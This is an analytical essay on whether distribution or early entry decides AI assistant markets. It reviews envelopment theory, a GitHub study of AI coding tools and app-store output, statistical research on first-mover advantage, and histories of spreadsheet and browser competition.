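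Eisenmann and colleagues use a simple model to show how a bundle can take customers even without a discount. Two companies, an attacker and a target, each have a monopoly and charge a price that half of potential customers will pay. A person's liking for one product is unrelated to their liking for the other. The attacker copies the target's product and sells it only as a pair with its own, for the sum of the old prices. Anyone who thought the attacker's original product was worth its old price now does better to buy the pair than to buy the target's product alone. This group includes half of the target's customers, so the target loses half its sales to a copy that is no better and no cheaper, and network effects then make the loss worse.

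The model depends on the attacker refusing to sell its main product separately. If customers can still buy it alone, those who prefer the target's product can ignore the bundle. The strategy works best when the two products share many users or when supplying them together saves a lot of money.

Eisenmann and colleagues assessed how 42 attempts at envelopment stood in 2010. The target had largely or completely lost its position in only four: RealNetworks, the browser maker Netscape, the podcasting company Odeo and the makers of handheld organisers. In 30 cases the attacker entered successfully but the target held on, and in eight the attack failed or was going badly. These numbers don't give a success rate, because the researchers chose cases for variety rather than representativeness. Some of the judgements also dated quickly. The researchers counted Blockbuster's move into renting DVDs by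 post, in competition with Netflix, as a successful entry in July 2010, but Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy that September.

Users can usually ignore an assistant that comes with a phone or an office program. Someone who finds Gemini on a new Android phone can still open ChatGPT. Bundling makes them more likely to try Gemini, but does not force them to choose between the two.

### The version for AI

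People who apply this reasoning to AI usually argue that neither a good model nor a good application stays rare for long, because the leading models are becoming too similar for most users to tell apart and AI has made software cheap to write. In their view, the places where people already spend their time, such as a phone's home screen, a search page or an office program, remain few, so a company that controls one can win with an assistant that is merely good enough.

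EMARKETER makes the access part of the argument most directly. Besides Google's products, it cites Microsoft, which has put Copilot in Windows and Microsoft 365, and Meta, which has put Meta AI in Facebook and Instagram. In the same June 2026 article, it advises marketers to check how their brands appear across several chatbots. EMARKETER sells research to marketers, who have more reason to buy it if the market is split among many products.

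In June 2026, Ben Thompson, who writes the subscription newsletter Stratechery, applied the "good enough" part of the argument to Apple, writing that its new Siri was not state of the art but would do as long as it worked. The premise that companies have similar models appears in McKinsey Quarterly's *From AI table stakes to AI advantage*, which says that most companies use the same language models, so the models give none of them an edge. McKinsey is a consultancy that sells advice on what else might give them one. These interests don't make the claims false, but none of the three sources tests whether access decides who wins.

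Academic writers who start from Teece tend to name scarce assets other than distribution. In his 2018 paper, Teece observed that much deep-learning software was open to everyone, which made good data and a distinctive product more important. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, ask whether AI companies can keep their knowledge from leaking out and whether newcomers need specialised infrastructure that incumbents control. They expect a few large firms to dominate, and suggest that shared access to those assets could help prevent it. They also see some hope in a "rogue" technology giant that releases its models openly to hurt its rivals. The economist Joshua Gans credits them with turning the common presumption that an existing large firm will win into a reasoned prediction.

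In *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026) agree that access to a model no longer gives the companies using it an advantage, but think the scarce asset is employees who use it well. They present a framework and no data.

Teece's theory predicts that profits will go to whoever controls the complement that is hardest to obtain. For AI, that could be distribution, but it could also be computing power or data. Google has plenty of all three, so its success would not show which one mattered.

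### Cheap code and flat downloads

If AI has made code easy to produce but users are still hard to reach, there should be a lot more software without a matching rise in use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the best available test of this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, and combined the public record of their work with confidential usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells its Copilot coding tool.

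Demirer and colleagues compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, a synchronous agent writes and edits code while the developer watches, and an asynchronous agent works alone on a task. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who had not, and who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. They also required the comparison developer to be active on the matching date, because people often adopt a tool at the start of a busy period. The two groups had similar trends before adoption, and applying the same method to two coding tools that don't use AI showed very small effects. But developers chose whether to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

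The effect shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three generations of tools (1 = no effect) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

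Commits thus rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing and combining code. In their model, if output at one stage rises by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor

***G* = [θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

Here θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Doubling code then raises output by 43% at the next stage and 25% at the one after. Even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. The model is highly simplified, since it uses the same two values at every stage.

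The drop from 180% to 30% is therefore not evidence about distribution. It occurs before users have a chance to find the product.

The evidence on users comes from a separate part of the study, which covers entire app stores, not just developers who adopted AI. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline. Demirer and colleagues measured how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, counting ratings for iPhone apps and downloads for Android apps and Chrome extensions. Between 2024 and 2025, total use was roughly flat on iPhones and Android and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to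 86% during 2025.

Three explanations fit these results. The additional apps may be poor, because easier coding lets people publish projects that were not worth the effort before. Distribution may be scarce, because a store's rankings and recommendations can show people only so many apps. Or demand may be scarce, because people have limited time and already have apps that meet most of their needs. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the new apps are poor or just hard to discover. At one point they also claim to rule out that the new apps suit particular users better, because such apps would have found at least a small audience. This goes too far, because an app that suits someone perfectly will still get no downloads if that person never sees it.

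An app store could test whether poor distribution holds new apps back by showing a random selection of them to many more people and recording how many keep using them. If people kept the promoted apps as often as they keep older ones, distribution had been the obstacle. If they soon deleted the promoted apps, the problem was quality or demand.

The study supports one part of the scarcity argument, that writing more code does not by itself bring more users. It offers less evidence about large AI products. Demirer and colleagues left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled, so their data can't be used to measure how much a company gains from controlling distribution. Their data also covers barely a year after the first widely used coding agents appeared, and new products can take longer than that to catch on.

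### Reach, trial and retention

A simple formula shows how much distribution can do for a product:

**users = reach × trial rate × retention**

Reach is the number of people who come across the product, the trial rate is the share of them who try it, and retention is the share of those people who still use it some months later. The numbers below are invented.

| | Reach | Trial rate | Retention | Users |
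|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 50 million | 40% | 50% | 10 million |
| Incumbent | 500 million | 10% | 20% | 10 million |

The incumbent puts a button for its assistant in an email program that 500 million people use. Most ignore it, and most of those who press it do so out of curiosity and don't come back. The pioneer reaches a tenth as many people, but many of them sought it out because they had a use for it. Its trial rate is four times as high and its retention two and a half times as high, so both products keep the same number of users.

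The incumbent has more room to grow, however. If it improves its assistant until retention reaches 40%, it will have 20 million users. To match that at its current reach and trial rate, the pioneer would have to retain everyone who tried its product. A company can't have more users than the number of people it reaches, and the incumbent reaches ten times as many people as the pioneer.

The three factors also affect one another. When a company extends its reach, the people it adds are usually less interested, so its trial rate and retention tend to fall. Doubling reach will then produce less than twice as many users.

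### Objections and replies

Critics of the scarcity argument can point to companies whose products failed despite enormous reach. Google could promote its products to everyone who used its search engine, but Eisenmann and colleagues list its social network Orkut, its Twitter rival Buzz and its encyclopedia Knol among failed attacks. eBay had an even stronger position in online payments because it ran the auctions where people needed to pay one another, but its payment service, Billpoint, still lost to PayPal.

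Defenders of the argument can reply that eBay then bought PayPal, just as Google bought YouTube after its own video service failed. A company with a large, profitable channel can afford several attempts, and can buy the winner if they all fail. Several of Google's failures were also in markets with strong network effects. An AI assistant is useful from the first day, even if none of the user's friends have it, so distribution should matter more. But weak network effects also make it easy for users to leave, so retention is still a problem.

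A second objection is that a much better product can attract users without existing distribution. OpenAI had no phone operating system or office software, and ChatGPT still gained more than a billion users. A product's reach can also grow as users recommend it. If each of the pioneer's 10 million users in the example persuades five new people to look at the product, its reach doubles to 100 million, and it gains another 10 million users if the other rates stay the same.

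Disposable nappies are an older example. Johnson & Johnson, already a large consumer-goods company, owned the pioneering brand, Chux, which cost about 9 cents a nappy. Procter & Gamble spent years finding a more absorbent material and a cheaper way to manufacture it, and in 1966 it began selling Pampers across the United States at 5.5 cents. The US market grew from $10 million that year to $370 million in 1973, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew Chux.

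Neither case refutes Teece. Procter & Gamble also had excellent distribution, so the contest shows that product and price decide the winner when both sides can reach customers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before the market had settled on a design, which is when Teece expects sales channels to matter least. Under his theory, a better product can also win users until rivals can copy it. Whether a lead of a few months is enough depends on how quickly people form habits and whether they keep them after a rival catches up.

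The third objection is that the models have not converged in capability. Demirer and colleagues provide some evidence that users still notice the differences and care about them. Weekly adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose sharply around the release of a new model, Opus 4, in May 2025. Adoption of OpenAI's Codex jumped the next month when it gained internet access. The tools' effects on developers' output also followed the timing of major model launches.

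Those who think distribution decides which products win can answer that programmers are unusual, because they can see whether code runs and they save hours when it does. Someone who asks an assistant to set a reminder or summarise an email may be just as happy with a weaker model, which is Thompson's point about Siri. The scarcity argument is more plausible for short everyday tasks than for long technical ones. It may apply less widely if ordinary users start to give assistants longer and harder work, because they would then notice differences between models more easily.

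## Statistical studies of entry order across product categories

Cases such as EMI's scanner show that pioneers can lose their markets, but not how often this happens. Since the late 1970s, researchers have studied this by comparing early and later entrants across many product categories. Early studies found that pioneers had a strong advantage. Later researchers found a smaller advantage or none, and questioned whether early entry caused any advantage that pioneers had.

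### The databases that favoured pioneers

Much of the early evidence came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database in which companies described their own business units. Someone in each unit classified the unit as one of the pioneers, an early follower or a late entrant. Golder and Tellis collected the average market shares that several research teams had calculated from the PIMS data.

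| Businesses in PIMS (number) | Pioneers | Early followers | Late entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods (371) | 29% | 17% | 12% |
| Industrial goods (1,209) | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| Start-ups (129) | 24% | 10% | 10% |
| Consumer goods, in industries with many competitors (156) | 12% | 7% | 6% |

Pioneers had the largest share in every group. About 70% of the market leaders in the Profit Impact of Market Strategies (PIMS) database were pioneers, and almost half of the pioneers led their markets.

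Glen Urban and colleagues reached a similar result in 1986 with ASSESSOR, a separate dataset on consumer brands. They estimated that the second brand to enter a category gets 71% of the pioneer's share and the third gets 58%. In a category with three brands, the pioneer would have 1/(1 + 0.71 + 0.58), or about 44% of sales, compared with 31% for the second brand and 25% for the third.

Factors other than timing explained some of this difference. In the ASSESSOR data, the estimated penalty for late entry fell by about a fifth once Urban and colleagues controlled for advertising, positioning and their other variables. In PIMS, William Robinson and Claes Fornell found that pioneering had no significant effect of its own on share after they controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. This may be because better firms happened to enter first. Or entering first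 may have given firms time to build better products, in which case the adjustment removed part of the advantage that Robinson and Fornell were trying to measure.

Journalists and some academics also relied on a 1983 article in *Advertising Age*, which reported that 19 of 25 brands that led their categories in 1923 still led them sixty years later. The list shows that leadership can last, but its compilers chose brands that were leading in 1923, whether or not they had been first. Gillette was on it, although Star had sold safety razors 27 years before Gillette. Wrigley entered chewing gum 21 years after the pioneer.

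PIMS defined a pioneer as "one of the pioneers", and 52% of the businesses said they were one, sometimes several in the same category. Staff at a successful firm may never have heard of the companies that came before it. Both PIMS and ASSESSOR also left out firms that had failed.

### Searching for the pioneers that failed

To find the missing firms, Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 categories and took usable information from 450 articles and 125 books. They preferred accounts written when each category was new. In the 1960s, for example, *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants, a description that would probably make a reader today think of McDonald's.

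The main results cover 36 categories, because nobody could identify the first seller in 14 very old ones, such as tea and soap. Of the 36, 17 were fairly recent consumer products, 12 came from the *Advertising Age* list and seven had a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. The last two groups should have biased the results in favour of pioneers. Studying only established categories should have done the same, because it excluded firms that pioneered products nobody wanted, which do even worse.

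| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the category at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

Only four pioneers led their categories: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, RCA in colour television and Bell in telephones. Golder and Tellis thought early entry clearly explained the result only for Crisco. Bell, for instance, came to dominate telephones after it agreed to pay Western Union 20% of its revenue for 17 years to settle a patent dispute.

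Pioneers of durable goods failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% for pioneers of goods that people use up and buy again. Golder and Tellis attributed the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer led for a median of five years. The mean was 12 years, because a few pioneers led for much longer. Early leaders in these categories entered five years after the pioneer, compared with 13 years across all categories.

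The comparison with early leaders is uneven, however, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already won the largest share of a growing market. A firm can't choose that outcome the way it can choose to enter late. Golder and Tellis also did not count the followers that entered late and failed, so their study can't show that waiting helps.

Tellis and Golder suggested that early leaders succeeded because they saw an opportunity and committed large resources to it, but they didn't measure advertising, price, product quality or distribution. Their later article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *First to Market, First to Fail?*, named five causes of lasting leadership: vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and the use of existing assets. Vision and persistence are easy to find in a company that won, but losing companies may have had them too.

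### How failures change the average

Survivor bias would almost double the average market share of pioneers in Golder and Tellis's data. Of the 36 pioneers, 17 failed and 19 survived, and the survivors had an average share of 19%. Counting each failure as zero brings the average for all 36 down to 10% (19 × 19% ÷ 36).

Failures therefore account for 9 of the roughly 20 percentage points between this 10% and the 30% or so in PIMS and ASSESSOR. Golder and Tellis thought the other 11 points arose mainly because successful followers were misclassified as pioneers in the surveys.

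Leaving failed entrants out of a study inflates the average market share of both pioneers and followers. Whether this survivor bias exaggerates the pioneers' lead depends on which group fails more often.

### A study in which pioneers outlasted followers

A 2002 study of American industrial goods compared the survival of 167 pioneers and 267 early followers in markets that began between the 1960s and the 1980s. The researchers traced them through the *Thomas Register*, a national buying guide. After five years, 87% of the pioneers and 70% of the followers were still in the market. After ten years, the figures were 66% and 48%.

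Part of the pioneers' lead came from the period when they had no competitors. When the researchers started the clock in the year the first follower arrived, the gap in ten-year survival fell from 18 points to 7, which was not statistically significant by itself. Pioneers were still more likely to survive in a fuller analysis that adjusted for firm size, industry growth and other differences. Followers did best when they entered about two years after the pioneer, which gave them time to learn from it before it became too strong.

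These results are compatible with those of Golder and Tellis. A third of the pioneers in the *Thomas Register* had gone within ten years, a high failure rate, but more than half of the followers had gone too. Golder and Tellis counted more failures partly because they covered a much longer period, more than a century in some categories.

The two teams also defined markets and pioneers differently. The *Thomas Register* divides products finely, with 128 kinds of light in its 1999 edition, so the first firm in one of its categories may have already made something similar. It also leaves out most firms that sell only locally. Golder and Tellis, by contrast, counted Trommer's Red Letter, a local Brooklyn beer, as the pioneer of light beer. Leaving out small local attempts makes pioneering look safer, as does excluding markets that lasted less than ten years, as the 2002 researchers did.

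The novelty of the product may also matter. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, separated industrial markets for really new products from those for incremental improvements. In the markets for incremental improvements, 184 pioneers had significantly higher survival rates than 298 early followers. In the markets for really new products, 55 pioneers did no better than 101 early followers, although a moderate difference could go undetected in samples that small.

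If followers fail more often than pioneers, a study of survivors can understate the pioneer's lead. In PIMS, surviving industrial pioneers had an average market share of 29% and early followers 21%, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. If both groups had survived at the ten-year rates from the *Thomas Register*, counting failures as zero would reduce the averages to 19% (29% × 0.66) and 10% (21% × 0.48), a ratio of 1.9 to 1. This is only an illustration because the two sources cover different firms, but it shows that survivor bias can make pioneers look much more successful than they are without exaggerating their lead over followers.

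### Market share and profit give different answers

VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, tested whether researchers' methods affected their findings. They recorded the method used in each statistical test in the literature and whether the test found an advantage. Tests that measured success by market share were much more likely to find one than tests that used profit, survival or another measure. Tests were also more likely to find an advantage when researchers had picked individual industries to study or had not measured the entrants' competitive strength.

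VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that leaving out failed firms affected whether a test found a first-mover advantage, as one would expect if followers fail about as often as pioneers. Their data suggested that tests with none of the questionable features would find an advantage no more often than expected by chance. However, they counted positive results, and a test with a small sample can easily miss a small but real advantage.

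Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of 4,480 firms in China in which foreign investors that entered early had a small but significant advantage in market share and little or none in profit. The results also depend on when researchers measure performance. In a study of 96 foreign-owned companies in China, early entrants had higher returns on sales and equity, but in their first three years of operation their return on investment was only a little over half that of late entrants.

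The most important evidence on profit also comes from PIMS, the source of the 29% market share figure. Boulding and Christen used PIMS data in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (2003) and found that pioneers' early profit advantage turned into a disadvantage after about 12 to 14 years, for both consumer and industrial goods. Pioneers could keep a profit advantage if they had patent protection, a strong market position, and customers who had little to learn about the product.

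A firm can be right to enter first even if it ends up at a long-term disadvantage, because early profits are worth more than later ones. Suppose a pioneer earns $2 million a year more than it would have as a follower for 13 years, then $3 million a year less for the next 13. Over the 26 years, it earns $13 million less. But if it could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, the early gains are worth about $14 million at the time of entry and the later shortfall only about $6 million.

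New technology can end the advantage sooner. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) followed European mobile phone companies over several years to test Suarez and Lanzolla's idea that fast-changing markets and technologies erode an early lead. Companies that had been first with 2G networks had advantages in market share and profit, but lost both when 3G networks arrived. This is better evidence than comparing unrelated industries, because the companies and their customers were largely the same before and after the change. However, mobile operators need government licences, so regulators partly decide who enters and when.

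### Firms that choose to go first

Pioneers and followers often differ in skills and resources. Robinson, Fornell and Mary Sullivan found in 1992 that firms with strong finance skills and heavy research spending were more likely to pioneer, while firms with strong marketing skills tended to enter later. Franco et al. (2009) found that early entry helped firms with strong technology survive but did not help technically weak ones.

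Success can also cause early entry. Samsung had to invest heavily before it could make advanced memory chips, but it then used the high early profits from each generation to develop the next. Evidence that Samsung was both early and profitable doesn't alone show which caused the other.

Cirik and Makadok (2023), in *First-Mover Advantages versus First-Mover Benefits*, proposed separating two quantities that researchers had treated as one. They define a first-mover advantage as the difference between the pioneer's performance and the follower's. A first-mover benefit is the difference between the pioneer's performance and what the same firm would have achieved as a follower. The relationship between them is

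**observed advantage = benefit of going first + difference between the firms**

Suppose a strong firm enters first and earns $100 million, and a weaker firm follows and earns $60 million. The observed advantage is $40 million. If the strong firm would have earned $90 million by following, it gained only $10 million by going first, and the other $30 million came from being the better firm. If it would have earned $110 million by following, it lost $10 million by going first, even though it earned $40 million more than its rival.

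Cirik and Makadok used a mathematical model to predict how far the observed first-mover advantage would be from the true one, depending on how firms differ in resources and information. The model clarifies the problem but does not provide an estimate of the true advantage.

A lottery nearly solves the problem because it gives strong and weak firms the same chance of going first. *Three Essays on Entry Timing*, a Purdue dissertation connected with Makadok's work, studies the lottery Washington State used to admit cannabis shops to separate local markets. It finds that going first helped, but only for four quarters, and that the benefit was more likely where competition was more intense.

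This is the strongest evidence in this section that early entry can cause better performance. It is also among the narrowest, because the shops sold similar products under the same state rules, and a shop can't improve cannabis as quickly as a company can update software.

### Why people believe in first-mover advantage

Managers were much more confident about first-mover advantage than researchers were. Lisa Bolton, in *Believing in First Mover Advantage*, used surveys and experiments to investigate why. She first counted articles published between 1985 and 2002 that used the phrase "first mover". The phrase appeared with "advantage" in 61% of these articles in business magazines and 67% in leading newspapers, but in only 25% and 31% in two academic databases.

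Bolton then surveyed 4,819 managers and executives. On average they agreed that first movers have a significant advantage, rating their agreement 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read more business magazines agreed more strongly, although this doesn't show that the magazines persuaded them.

In the experiments, people read about two firms that launched similar products six months to a year apart and predicted which would do better. American participants favoured the first firm more strongly after listing typical features of American culture. Students in China also favoured it, but less than American students did. Bolton attributes this preference to reasoning from familiar situations in which it is good to be first, such as races and queues.

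The belief was hard to change. Students who listed four situations in which going first is a disadvantage still favoured the first firm about as much as students who listed none. Reading about a game of curling, a sport played by sliding stones across ice, in which the later stones decided the result made students only slightly less favourable to the first firm. Students who listed reasons why going first could be a disadvantage, rather than situations, ended up roughly neutral. So did students who saw the second firm described as a "rapid responder", but neither group came to prefer the second firm.

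Bolton also asked 85 marketing professionals to invest in one of the two firms, and 81% chose the first mover. Among those who had just described examples of first-mover disadvantage, 53% did. The groups were small, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

These experiments show that the belief is hard to change, but not that it is wrong. The two firms in most of Bolton's scenarios differed only in their launch dates. If going first gives even a small benefit on average, a person choosing between them should pick the earlier one. Participants would be wrong to expect a large or lasting advantage, or to apply the same rule to real firms that differ in other ways.

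The belief that winners were first can also distort the evidence, because people who hold it will describe a successful company as a pioneer. PIMS relied on company staff to make this classification.

### Applying the evidence to a four-year-old category

In 2026, Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He thinks researchers still haven't properly accounted for the pioneers that disappeared, and that luck matters more than they like to admit. But he considers pioneering a market, or at least a niche, the only good option for a small start-up, and he thinks being a late follower is a poor goal for any firm.

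His verdict is more negative than the published comparisons. In their 2012 review, he and Montgomery called first-mover advantages fairly common, especially in market share, and described the evidence on survival as very mixed. Part of the difference may come from the comparison each statement implies. Many pioneers do badly by any ordinary standard, but it is much less clear that they do worse than other entrants.

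The literature mostly suggests that it is too early to judge first-mover advantage in AI assistants. ChatGPT was still the largest assistant in 2026, four years after its release, but the typical post-war pioneer in Golder and Tellis's study led its market for five years. ChatGPT's survival so far is also weak evidence of an advantage, since 87% of the industrial pioneers and 70% of their early followers lasted five years. The change in profits that Boulding and Christen found would not appear until the mid-2030s.

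Golder and Tellis's results suggest an 11% chance that ChatGPT will lead in the long run if it is a typical market pioneer, and a 53% chance if it is a typical early leader. It is arguably both. The 11% figure is imprecise because it represents only four firms out of 36. If those 36 categories had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 3% and 26%.

Some findings give reason to expect a weak first-mover advantage in AI. Lieberman and Montgomery report that pioneers gain more market share when they have longer before competitors arrive, and OpenAI had only four months before Google released Bard. The high failure rate among pioneers of durable goods and the losses of the 2G operators suggest that an early lead is worth less when the technology keeps changing. But these findings apply to AI only by analogy. None of Golder and Tellis's categories was software. The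 closest were personal computers and video game consoles, whose makers could not improve a product overnight for everyone who already owned it.

The studies are least useful for deciding whether distribution matters more than being first. Lieberman and Montgomery conclude that price and advertising generally affect performance more than order of entry does, so a well-funded follower may be able to catch up, but they don't test the effect of distribution. To test it, researchers would have to record how each product reached its users as well as when it launched, then compare early and late entrants that had similar access to users.

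## Histories of software markets: spreadsheets, browsers, search, social networks and team chat

Histories of individual software markets offer evidence about distribution that the statistical studies lack. In spreadsheets, web browsers, search, social networks and team chat, the first product lost its market, sometimes to a company with powerful distribution and sometimes to one with almost none. Many winners had both a good product and a good channel, so it is often hard to tell which one explains their success.

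### Spreadsheets

Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston created VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, which went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. In January 1983 a start-up called Lotus released 1-2-3 at $495, about twice VisiCalc's price. Reviewers thought it was much better, and by October it was outselling VisiCalc. Lotus had no operating system or existing customers to help it, so its quick win is good evidence that a better product can be enough to overtake the first entrant. Lotus also benefited because many people buying IBM's new PC did not own a spreadsheet yet.

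Lotus, the maker of 1-2-3, bought VisiCalc, withdrew it in 1985 and led the spreadsheet market until Microsoft's Excel overtook 1-2-3 in the early 1990s. Microsoft had released Excel for Apple's Macintosh in 1985 and for the PC in late 1987. In *Major Markets*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis use old magazine reviews to argue that the better spreadsheet won both times. Of the comparative reviews they counted from a ten-year period, Excel won the most and 1-2-3 won only one. Both programs had list prices of about $500, so price does not explain why Excel overtook 1-2-3.

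Excel still needed years to catch up. Many businesses had written macros, small programs that automate repetitive work, and these might not run in another spreadsheet. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that users also expected the next version of Lotus to match Excel, and gave up on Lotus only after two disappointing versions.

The rival explanation is that Microsoft controlled the operating system. Excel for the PC ran under Windows, and when Windows became popular in 1990, Lotus did not have a Windows version of 1-2-3 ready. It had bet on OS/2, an operating system that Microsoft had developed with IBM and promoted to software companies. The consultancy Korn Ferry writes that Windows and Microsoft's office suite, which bundled Excel with other programs, blindsided Lotus. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the suite and the head start on Windows helped Excel, but they call these moves smart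 gambles, not an abuse of Microsoft's position.

Some evidence suggests that Excel won on quality. Reviewers were already praising it in 1987 and 1988, when few people used Windows. Excel also dominated on the Macintosh, where Apple controlled the operating system. FEE, a free-market foundation, published a review of Liebowitz and Margolis's work that emphasises this point. But Lotus had no Macintosh spreadsheet until the 1990s, so Excel won there without having to beat 1-2-3.

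Reviews also can't fully separate a product's quality from its maker's control of the operating system. By 1992 reviewers were comparing Windows versions, and they liked Excel partly because it suited Windows. If Microsoft's control of Windows helped it write a better Windows program, that control and Excel's quality weren't separate causes of Excel's success.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that network effects mattered much, because Excel's share rose steadily instead of accelerating once it became popular. But spreadsheet prices from 1987 to 1992 suggest that they did matter. *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software* found that a product with 1% more existing users had a price 0.75% higher, and that spreadsheets using Lotus's menu layout cost 46% more on average. Users were willing to pay for compatibility, but Lotus still lost the market to Excel.

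### Quality and leadership in 19 markets

*Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009) extended the use of reviews to 19 markets for personal computer products and services, mostly software. Two trained raters converted reviews from leading computer magazines into quality scores from 2 to 10. Tellis and colleagues then looked for switches, in which one brand passed another in market share or quality.

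The study found 34 cases in which one brand overtook another in market share. In 30 of them (88%), the brand that moved ahead had passed its rival in quality that year or shortly before, or was already better. Market leaders kept their position for an average of 3.8 years. Changes in quality also helped predict changes in share, but not the reverse, which is some evidence that reviewers were not just praising whatever was popular.

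Microsoft did not win every software market it entered. It released Microsoft Money in 1991, but the personal finance program Quicken had better reviews and kept its lead until at least 1997, when the data ends. Microsoft's brand and control of Windows were not enough to make a weaker product the market leader.

The study is weaker evidence on how much distribution adds when products are similar. Tellis and colleagues did not measure distribution, because they judged from their experience of these markets that it was not critical to their question. With 37 switches in quality, some would also have come before a switch in share by chance. The quality scores also depend on what reviewers value. Tellis and colleagues rate Excel below 1-2-3 until 1989, two years after many reviewers had called Excel the better product. Liebowitz and Margolis trace a similar anomaly in their own data to a magazine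 that gave great weight to speed. Excel came last in five of the magazine's seven speed tests because it had to draw graphics, although the magazine ranked it first for practicality.

### Browsers

Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first web browser in 1990, and Mosaic, from the University of Illinois, made browsing popular in 1993. Several of Mosaic's developers helped start Netscape, whose Navigator became the early leader. In January 1996 Navigator had more than 80% of browser use and Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 5%. By late summer 1998 each had about half.

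The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft that year, in *United States v. Microsoft*. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson's findings of fact, issued in November 1999, draw on internal emails and data that historians rarely get to see. The U.S. Department of Justice has put the part about distribution online as *Excluding Navigator from Important Distribution Channels* (2006).

Jackson found that most people got their browser with a new computer or from their internet provider. Downloads were slow and often failed, and people used fewer than 2% of mass-mailed discs as the sender intended.

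Microsoft pursued both main distribution channels. It put Internet Explorer in Windows 95 and prohibited computer makers from removing it. It later mixed the browser's code with Windows code so that deleting the browser's files would cripple the operating system. James Allchin, a senior executive, had asked colleagues in December 1996 who would win if Internet Explorer were only as good as Navigator. He answered, "The one with 80% market share", and concluded that Microsoft had to make more use of Windows.

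Microsoft also gave internet providers a place on the Windows desktop if they favoured its browser. In March 1996 AOL, the largest online service, agreed to build Internet Explorer into its software and to keep other browsers below 15% of the browsers it distributed. Microsoft later paid AOL to move existing subscribers to the new software.

Because not every provider signed such a deal, Jackson could compare Internet Explorer's share among subscribers to different providers.

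| Subscribers to | January 1997 | August 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers with no restrictions | about 20% | about 30% | +10 points |
| All providers | 22% | 49% | +27 points |
| AOL and its subsidiary CompuServe | 22% | 87% | +65 points |

This is the best evidence in the browser case for separating the effect of distribution from that of quality. All three groups started at about the same level, and Internet Explorer improved for all of them. It also came with every new Windows computer, whichever provider the buyer used. The additional 55 points at AOL and CompuServe therefore mostly reflect the deals. However, AOL's subscribers were less experienced than average, so they were probably more likely to use whatever browser they were given.

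Another part of the findings, the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Success of Microsoft's Effort to Maximize Internet Explorer's Usage Share* (2006), considers the role of quality. Jackson accepted that by late 1996 Microsoft had improved Internet Explorer enough that the average user could see little difference between it and Navigator, and that it would probably have gained less share without those improvements. But Internet Explorer's share began to rise faster months before version 4.0, the first to win many reviews against Navigator, and he concluded that superior quality was not responsible for the dramatic rise.

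Tellis and colleagues count browsers among the markets where quality led to leadership, because Internet Explorer passed Navigator in quality about a year before it passed it in market share. Both accounts can have the dates right, since a study that records only the year one product overtakes another will miss growth that began earlier.

Microsoft's economic witness was Richard Schmalensee, whose theory of pioneering brands explains why buyers stay with a product that works. He presented a survey in which Internet Explorer's gains during 1997 came from minor browsers, not from Navigator. Judge Jackson gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and its figures conflicted with those Microsoft used in its planning.

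The number of people online was growing so fast that Microsoft could gain market share without persuading many Navigator users to switch. Suppose 10 million people browse the web and 80% of them use Navigator. Another 10 million then come online, and 39% of them choose Navigator, its share of new users in late 1997 according to Microsoft's data. Navigator's overall share falls to about 60%, even though none of its users have left.

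Even Microsoft could not always win users through distribution. In 1997 it added a Channel Bar to the Windows desktop, with links to selected websites. Publishers expected so many visitors from it that one agreed to pay $10 million for a year's place, less a discount for favouring Internet Explorer. Users showed little interest, and Microsoft dropped the feature. Jackson did not find enough evidence that the deals with publishers had substantially harmed Navigator.

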